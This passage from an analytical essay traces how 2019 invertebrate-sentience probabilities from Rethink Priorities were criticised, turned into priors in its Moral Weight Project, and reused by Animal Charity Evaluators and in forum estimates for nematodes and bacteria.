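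Davis and Hurford replied mainly that people assessing the team's research and actions should be able to see what the researchers believed. Hurford also hoped that printing colleagues' disagreements alongside his figures would stop anyone from giving the figures too much weight.

People's decisions still depend on probabilities when the numbers are kept private, as Muehlhauser had recognized in his own case. A donor who divides money between bees and chickens without seeing Davis's figures may be relying on a less informed view. Schukraft's credences presumably influenced his advice in July to spend more on invertebrates, but readers could not inspect them.

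Nuño Sempere proposed stating the probability you expect to hold after another 1,000 hours of research. This deals with the spreadsheet problem more directly, because it turns one important caveat into a number. Sempere also suggested making the same forecast for 2,000 and 5,000 hours and combining the whole team's answers. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) made a similar case for estimates in general. Lewis argued that calling an event "fairly unlikely" when your best guess is 0.37 throws information away, and that it is better to give the 0.37 and add, for example, that an hour's thought might change it by a factor of two.

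Schukraft had complained that overly precise forecasts of complex events, such as a 16% chance that Latin America will dominate the plant-based seafood market by 2025, suggest that the forecaster does not appreciate the complexity. Lewis's format largely answers that complaint, but a very stable estimate can still depend on a philosophical guess. Another 1,000 hours of reading about *C. elegans* might barely change your credence, because people disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct, and more facts about the worm may not settle that.

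In a later review on the forum, a co-CEO of Rethink Priorities, one of the contributors, called the post a great showcase of how people can disagree about the same information, and thought it had helped the effective altruism movement take invertebrate welfare seriously. Another reviewer praised the post and the research behind it for going "beyond an all-or-nothing view" of animal sentience. The reviewer may have meant only that the post expressed uncertainty, since the team had defined sentience itself as all-or-nothing. A third complained that the post cited relatively few studies, did not address the intensity of experiences and did not define sentience.

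The complaint about the definition was fair, since the team had put the definition in a footnote to a different post. It also gives some support to Schukraft's worry, because readers had a table of probabilities without a clear statement of what they were probabilities of.

### Precaution without a probability

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) proposes a way to act on the evidence without agreeing on a number. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. Sentience does not have to be likely. An animal that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

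Birch's candidates include coleoid cephalopods and all adult insects, not just the eusocial ones that Schukraft singled out. Birch classes spiders, gastropods (snails, slugs and their relatives), nematodes and insect larvae as investigation priorities. Among decapods, the suborder that contains crabs, lobsters and crayfish qualifies as a candidate, while the one that contains the main farmed shrimp is only an investigation priority. This supports Schukraft's warning about generalizing, because a single score for "decapods" would hide that difference in the evidence.

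Once an animal is a candidate, Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to debate which precautions are proportionate. Experts would advise them using standard confidence levels and a "probability yardstick", which assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase, such as "highly likely". With a yardstick, Duffy would not have had to guess what Waldhorn meant by "probably yes". Birch observes that people have their own probabilities of sentience but do not agree on precise figures, and argues that such figures should never dictate policy without proper scrutiny.

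Birch does not say how probable a "realistic possibility" has to be. One British government yardstick sets the phrase's lower bound at 40%, which Birch considers too high. Two people could therefore agree that bees are sentience candidates while one has a credence of 5% and the other 50%. This vagueness helps people agree on a law, but it is much less helpful to a funder choosing between bees and shrimp, the use Schukraft had in mind for probabilities.

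An earlier version of the approach, which Birch and four colleagues published in 2021, sets a more definite test. It has eight criteria, four of them about the nervous system:

- nociceptors
- brain regions that integrate information from different senses
- pathways connecting the nociceptors to those regions
- responses to harm that painkillers, similar drugs or the body's own chemicals can alter

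The other four are about behavior:

- trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining rewards
- flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound
- learning to avoid harm in ways that go beyond habituation and sensitization
- seeking out painkillers when injured

The framework recommends that animal welfare law treat a group's members as sentient if there is high or very high confidence that the group meets at least five criteria. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, stress that meeting this standard does not put the probability of sentience above 0.5 or any other particular value. Unconscious humans meet four of the criteria. The authors accept that the test will sometimes include animals that feel nothing, because the alternative is a greater risk of overlooking animals that suffer.

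They defend the threshold with a precedent. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to all warm-blooded animals, including birds. By their count, birds met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence on the research available in 1969, while adult flies and cockroaches now meet six. They argue that if it was right to protect birds on weaker evidence, meeting five criteria should be enough for insects.

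One objection is that birds were more likely to be sentient in the first place. Fischer and colleagues reply that this was much less obvious in 1970, when many psychologists were behaviorists and regarding birds as automata was more reasonable than it is now. But we now know how much stronger the evidence for birds became, and that is hard to ignore when we judge the decision. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds because the law excluded birds used in research and farming.

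The objection also shows that a count of criteria leaves out any prior reasons for thinking an animal sentient. If two animals each meet six criteria, you should be more confident about the one for which those reasons are stronger. To say how much more confident, you need something like a probability.

The 2025 paper also addresses the problem of generalizing from a few species. Most of the evidence on bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, although most species in that order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. It suggests using evolutionary history to decide how widely a finding applies. The genes behind nociception are ancient, and every insect studied so far has at least some of them, so fleas and scorpionflies probably do too. Social living, by contrast, evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve times within one subfamily of bees, so finding it in a few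 species is a poor guide to the rest.

### Credibility with scientists

Schukraft wanted biologists and neuroscientists to help with the research he had recommended in his cause profile. He wrote that scientists do not publish probabilities of sentience, and that Rethink Priorities was a new, non-academic group in a movement that was "sort of weird". He feared that published estimates would make the group's research look less than rigorous, and he thought that impression would not be entirely unfair.

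Some evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty does little damage to trust. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes research in which people became less confident in a number when they saw how uncertain it was, but did not lose trust in its source. But that research was about the general public, and Schukraft was worried about scientists.

Rethink Priorities' leaders seem to have valued academic standing less than Schukraft did. He later wrote that he would love to see more of his work in journals, but that the leadership generally thought the credibility and wider audience were not worth the researchers' time. One way around this was to collaborate, and the philosopher Bob Fischer had offered to co-write a paper based on Schukraft's report about how animals experience time.

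Fischer now works for Rethink Priorities and is the first author of the 2025 defense of Birch's framework. The other three authors declare consulting or advisory ties to Rethink Priorities. They include Meghan Barrett, a biologist at Indiana University, and Alexandra Schnell of Cambridge, whose doubts about tool use in octopuses Waldhorn cited in 2019. Schnell also helped write Birch's framework in 2021, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it. But the paper does show that publishing numbers in 2019 did not stop respected scientists from working with Rethink Priorities, though the numbers may have put others off.

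The paper fits Schukraft's description of scientific publishing, since it gives no probability that any animal is sentient. But Fischer and colleagues propose scoring the evidence numerically. For example, seeking painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one. Weak evidence could earn 25% of the points and robust evidence all of them. They admit the exact values may be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that numbers make disagreements more transparent and let people test whether a disagreement would change what anyone should do.

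This is close to the score that the reader asked for in June 2019, and the argument about disagreement is the one Hurford gave for publishing his probabilities. But a critic can challenge each weight separately, which nobody could do with Hurford's 30% for fruit flies. A 2024 podcast interview, *Meghan Barrett on challenging our assumptions about insects*, also has a segment on Barrett's own probability that insects are sentient.

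## How the numbers were reused, 2020 to 2026

Davis had not wanted anyone to use his 2019 figures as placeholders in calculations, but Rethink Priorities itself did so a little over three years later. In May 2021 it had begun the Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, to help funders compare work on different species. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer 2023) presented results for 11 farmed animals.

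The project estimated each animal's welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst it can feel, as a fraction of the human gap. The team first estimated the range assuming the animal is sentient, then multiplied it by the probability that it is. An animal with a range of 0.2 if sentient, and a 50% chance of being sentient, would get a final estimate of 0.1. For the probabilities, the team started from the answers Davis, Hurford and Waldhorn gave in 2019.

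Schukraft supplied none of these probabilities, but the model uses two of his credences on another subject. He thought there was about a 70% chance that animals differ, in ways that matter morally, in how fast they experience time. He gave about a 40% chance that flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, roughly tracks those differences. Rethink Priorities used these credences to adjust the welfare ranges for flicker-fusion frequency, with a combined weight of 28%.

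### Turning three opinions into priors

Duffy built the starting probabilities, or priors, by weighting the three 2019 authors equally. Duffy fitted a curve to Davis's low, best and high figures. For Hurford, Duffy used Hurford's "after" figure plus or minus a tenth of its value, so 30% for fruit flies became roughly 27 to 33%. That range is far narrower than Davis's 5 to 50%, though Hurford had claimed no more expertise than Davis.

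Waldhorn had given only words, so Duffy divided the scale from 0 to 100% into six intervals:

| Waldhorn's category | Duffy's interval |
|---|---|
| Very probably yes | 90–100% |
| Probably yes | 65–90% |
| Possibly yes | 50–65% |
| Possibly no | 35–50% |
| Probably no | 10–35% |
| Very probably no | 0–10% |

These intervals affect the results more than their one-third weight suggests, because Waldhorn's categories usually translate into higher numbers than Davis or Hurford gave. The interval Duffy attached to Waldhorn's "probably yes" for honey bees has a midpoint of 77.5%, and a third of that is about 26 percentage points, more than half of the 45% average prior. Waldhorn's categories also account for more than half of the average prior for every other invertebrate in the model except octopuses.

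### The update

Duffy then adjusted the priors using an extended version of the 2019 table of features, running 10,000 simulations for each animal. In each one, the program picked a probability for every feature at random from the credence bucket that the reviewers had chosen, then used it to decide whether the animal had the feature. Even a "likely no" therefore gave the animal some chance of having the feature, but "unknown" counted as zero.

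The program then added up the animal's features and compared the total with a total for unconscious processes in humans. Duffy's description implies this formula:

updated probability = prior × (animal's total ÷ unconscious human total)^¼

If the animal's total equals the unconscious human total, the probability stays the same. If it is twice as large, the probability rises by about 19%, for example from 40% to 48%. If it is 16 times as large, the probability doubles. Duffy called the exponent of one quarter "somewhat arbitrary" and thought one half or one sixth equally justified.

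Duffy modeled the rule loosely on Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. Bayes' theorem requires two probabilities that nobody knows: that of seeing the evidence if the animal is sentient, and that of seeing it if the animal is not. Duffy's rule can also produce probabilities above 100%, which Bayes' theorem cannot. Duffy presumably capped the results, since none of the reported percentiles exceeds 99%.

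Duffy tried five sets of features and chose the one limited to features that the team was confident mattered. These are some of the results:

| Animal | Prior (mean) | Updated (mean) | Updated (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 74.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Honey bees | 45.0% | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| Crabs | 43.4% | 42.6% | 30.8% |
| Fruit flies | 42.5% | 45.1% | 32.9% |
| Black soldier flies | 45.7% | 29.4% | 21.8% |
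| Ants | 33.4% | 30.0% | 23.4% |
| Spiders | 31.6% | 25.7% | 20.8% |
| Sea hares | 16.0% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Earthworms | 10.7% | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| *C. elegans* | 7.8% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the invertebrate figures moved by only a few percentage points. The main exception is black soldier flies, which farmers raise for animal feed. Duffy gave them the same prior as fruit flies, though the two starting means differ slightly in the published results, and their final figure was well below the fruit fly's. Much of that gap probably exists because biologists study fruit flies more intensively, and a feature that nobody has looked for in an animal adds nothing to its total. The black soldier fly's mean also depends on the choice of exponent, and would have fallen to about 19% with one half instead of one quarter.

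The 2023 update also double-counted evidence. Davis, Hurford and Waldhorn gave their 2019 answers after a year spent compiling the first version of the table, so their answers already reflected much of the evidence in it. The small exponent limits the effect of counting that evidence again, but it also means that the update added little. Michael St. Jules asked whether the main achievement was to add species and model the uncertainty, since the old estimates had barely changed. That seems a fair description for the animals in the 2019 post.

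### Where the roundworm figure came from

Other people have since used the 6.8% estimate for *C. elegans*. In 2019, Davis had estimated under 1% and Hurford under 2%, and Waldhorn had answered "probably no".

The average prior was 7.8%, and about 96% of it comes from a single "probably no" label, whose author had declined to give numbers. Duffy's interval for that label has a midpoint of 22.5%, which contributes 7.5 percentage points when averaged across three people. Davis and Hurford together account for the remaining 0.3 points.

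Duffy did not publish a version with a different interval. If "probably no" had meant 0 to 10%, with a midpoint of 5%, the average prior would have been about 2%. If the update had then lowered that prior by the same proportion as in Duffy's version, the result would have been about 1.7%, a quarter of the published figure.

The median of 0.4% is much lower than the mean because two thirds of the simulations started from Davis's or Hurford's very low figures. Neither number is a good summary of three estimates that differed this much. But multiplying a probability by a population to get an expected number of sentient animals requires the mean, which depends almost entirely on the interval for Waldhorn's phrase.

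### Crabs standing in for salmon

Five of the animals in the model had not been in the 2019 post, so Duffy used the priors of other animals: the cow prior for pigs, the fruit fly prior for black soldier flies, the crab prior for salmon and carp, and the earthworm prior for silkworms. Nobody had assessed shrimp against the list of features, so Duffy used the crab prior as their final probability.

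Silkworms are the larvae of a moth, so they are insects, not worms. With the fruit fly prior, their average probability would have been about 32% instead of 8.2%. There is a case for treating larvae more cautiously than adult insects, as Birch does, but earthworms are a strange substitute for either larvae or adult insects.

The shrimp figure is easier to defend. In the comments on *The shrimp bet*, a forum post about farmed shrimp, Fischer argued that if crabs and lobsters process pain, we should not expect shrimp to lack the ability without reason to think that they lost it or that crabs and lobsters evolved it separately. He accepted that the direct evidence on the main farmed species was not yet strong.

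That argument does not apply to fish, which are much more closely related to cows than to crabs. St. Jules raised this when the welfare ranges came out, because bees had a higher median (0.071) than salmon (0.056). He suspected the crab prior was the main reason. He pointed out that Muehlhauser had given rainbow trout, which belong to the salmon family, a 70% chance of having the kind of consciousness Muehlhauser would care about, and Gazami crabs only 20%. St. Jules suggested three "relatively small fixes", which were to use the trout figure, use the octopus prior, or ask the original three authors about fish.

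A rough calculation supports him. If salmon started with a 70% probability of sentience, their updated probability would rise to about 73% and their welfare range to about 0.09, which is above the figure for bees.

St. Jules also thought the treatment of unknowns might have counted against fish. He would have given nearly all the weight to a few signs of intense suffering, such as panic-like behavior and heightened sensitivity to pain after an injury. Researchers had found some evidence of these in salmon and carp, but nobody had studied them in bees.

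Fischer replied that the team did not place much weight on the particular numbers, and that small changes to the method could change both the figures and the ranking. He expected many such changes to narrow the differences between species. His reply does not explain why a fish should start with a crab's probability. Rethink Priorities had found it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but kept the result because it worried about bias toward vertebrates and knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. It could have asked Davis, Hurford and Waldhorn for a salmon figure, which would have been no more arbitrary than the other priors.

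The borrowed prior also conflicts with Rethink Priorities' stated view. Rethink Priorities saw no good argument for a credence below 30% that normal adult salmon and carp are sentient, but in Duffy's results for salmon, one simulation in twenty gives a probability of sentience below 8%. For the invertebrates in the project, Rethink Priorities set a floor of 1%.

### How a charity evaluator used the results

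Rethink Priorities called its welfare ranges "placeholders", though the best available, and hoped they would guide decisions that could not wait for better research. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities to donors, uses the median estimates as one input to a scoring sheet that ranks groups of animals by how much good a charity could do for them. In the sheet, pigs have a welfare range of 1, chickens 0.639, carp 0.19, shrimp 0.059 and silkworms 0.003.

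ACE averaged each of these Rethink Priorities figures with its own team's score and an "egalitarian factor" of 1, which is the same for every animal. For silkworms, the three numbers are 0.003, 0.0165 and 1, which average 0.34. Rethink Priorities' figure for pigs is more than 300 times its figure for silkworms, but after the averaging, the pig figure is only about three times as large.

ACE converted the averages to a scale from 1 to 7, then multiplied them by the number of animals and a score for how badly the animals live. On this measure, farmed land invertebrates are almost ten times as large a problem as farmed pigs. If ACE had used Rethink Priorities' figures instead of the converted averages, pigs would have been about five times as large a problem as the invertebrates. The final ranking also accounts for how neglected each group is and how easy it is to help. In that ranking, the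 invertebrates score 4.9 and pigs 4.4.

Schukraft's fear that people would give published numbers too much attention applies less here, because raising the silkworm number tenfold would increase the average by less than 0.01. His worry about generalizing applies better, because the silkworm number is used for all farmed land invertebrates, including crickets, mealworms and black soldier flies. Rethink Priorities' published median for black soldier flies is more than six times the one for silkworms, and the silkworm number itself started from opinions about earthworms.

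### Soil nematodes and bacteria

Vasco Grilo, who writes cost-effectiveness analyses on the forum, extended the figures to animals that Rethink Priorities had left out of its welfare ranges. In mid-2025, he estimated the welfare range of soil nematodes at about 0.0000067. He started from Rethink Priorities' welfare range for silkworms, 0.002, rather than the *C. elegans* probability, and scaled it down by neuron count, using curves he had fitted to Rethink Priorities' results for other species. Rethink Priorities has never published a welfare range for nematodes.

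There are about 490 quintillion nematodes in the world's soil, so even this tiny range produced enormous totals. Grilo estimated that GiveWell's top charities, which are recommended as cheap ways to save human lives, affect soil animals about 90,000 times as much as they affect people. The reasoning is that people who survive need food, growing it takes cropland, and cropland usually contains fewer soil animals than the land it replaces.

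Whether having fewer soil animals is good depends on whether their lives are bad. Grilo relied on a guess from Google's AI model Gemini that they are, but he allowed for so much uncertainty that the probability of nematodes having bad lives was only 58.7%. A reader put the same question to ChatGPT and got positive values for nematodes, mites and springtails, which would reverse the conclusion. Grilo later said that the effect on soil animals could range from negligible to billions of times the effect on people, depending on how welfare scales with neuron count. Under his preferred assumption, it was about 40 times the effect on people.

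Grilo (2025), a July post titled *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, does use the 6.8%. Grilo had found a spreadsheet with nematode results for two of the nine models behind Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. He set the other seven to zero, which gave a minimum welfare range of 0.0483 if nematodes are sentient. He then multiplied this by 6.8% to get 0.0033, which is about 490 times his earlier extrapolation and higher than the published median for silkworms. With a sextillion (10^21) nematodes on Earth, their total welfare could change by about 400 million times as much as that of all humans.

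Grilo assumed that bacteria are to nematodes as nematodes are to humans, so he multiplied 6.8% by 6.8% to get 0.46% for bacteria. This is about 460,000 times the highest probability Davis gave for prokaryotes. Squaring the nematode figure also turns a fourfold error in it into a sixteenfold error for bacteria. But bacteria are so numerous that they would outweigh humans even at Davis's upper limit.

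Grilo thought the true welfare ranges were much smaller than these and recommended being "highly sceptical" of Rethink Priorities' figures. But he still expected effects on microorganisms to be much larger than those on nematodes, and effects on nematodes to be much larger than those on humans. His best argument against the figures is that a model that counts 37 features related to pleasure and pain cannot produce the very small numbers most people would expect for a bacterium. In that model, a "likely no" gives an organism a 12.5% chance of having a feature, on average. If sentient, an organism with a single "likely no" and nothing else would therefore have a welfare range of at least 0.3% of a human's, and one with a "likely no" for all 37 features would reach 12.5%.

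Fischer replied that the team had never meant the method to cover such organisms, and that we learn nothing about them by extending it to cases where sentience is extremely improbable. He admitted he had no precise cutoff for "extremely". The model was for questions such as whether anyone can rule out insects entirely, or whether hens matter so much more than carp that they should take priority even though there are fewer of them. According to a comment by Duffy that Grilo quotes, Fischer regarded adult insects as the edge cases and included silkworms only to see what the model implied.

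Restricting a model to the cases it was built for is reasonable, but the published averages, 8.2% for silkworms and 6.8% for *C. elegans*, make the boundary hard to see. The medians, 3.9% and 0.4%, separate them much better. If Fischer did not think the model really applied to silkworms, that also undermines ACE's use of silkworms to represent every farmed insect.

### Whether the probability of sentience is the right question

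Fischer told Grilo that Rethink Priorities now stands behind only what it published in a later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Fischer's *New Open Access Book* announced it as a reworking of the project for Oxford University Press. The book combines three models, and the probability of sentience still matters a great deal. According to Grilo's comments on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, the book gives shrimp a 40% chance of being sentient. It gives 10% weight to an "equality model", in which any sentient animal has the same welfare range as a human.

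Under that model, a shrimp's welfare range after adjusting for sentience equals its probability of sentience, 0.40. The model has a 10% weight, so it contributes 0.04 to the book's overall average for shrimp, which the forum post *Might intense agony be widespread* reports as 0.08. About half of that average therefore comes from the probability of sentience and the model's 10% weight.

The post Grilo was commenting on argues that people who debate whether shrimp are sentient are arguing about the wrong number. You could be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think they feel it too faintly to take priority over pigs. Evidence that an animal is sentient does not settle how much it can suffer, which may be far harder to determine.

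The philosopher Derek Shiller disagreed in April 2026. He thought that a shrimp's small brain makes it more likely that shrimp feel nothing, but not much more likely that they have only weak feelings. In his view, the strength of a pain may depend on its role in the animal's mind, such as how completely it takes over attention, and pain could play that role as fully in a small brain as in a large one. He therefore thought that most of the doubt about shrimp should be reflected in the probability that they are sentient. The post's author replied that not knowing how shrimp compare with humans is no reason to assume that they are similar.

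Grilo agreed with the post and doubted that low probabilities of sentience are people's real reason for ignoring shrimp. He calculated that driving 10 kilometers in Britain without a seatbelt causes a death about once in 73 million trips, yet people wear seatbelts. A 40% chance of sentience is 29 million times higher. The comparison shows that 40% is not negligible, but wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, whereas money spent on shrimp could have helped other animals or people.

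For shrimp, the welfare range seems to be the larger unknown. Certainty that they are sentient would multiply their value by 2.5, while the book's equality model gives them a welfare range more than 1,000 times higher than its model based on the nervous system, which gives 0.035%. For roundworms, the probability of sentience is also very uncertain. The mean and median in Duffy's results differ by a factor of 17, and that gap depends mostly on what Waldhorn meant by "probably no".
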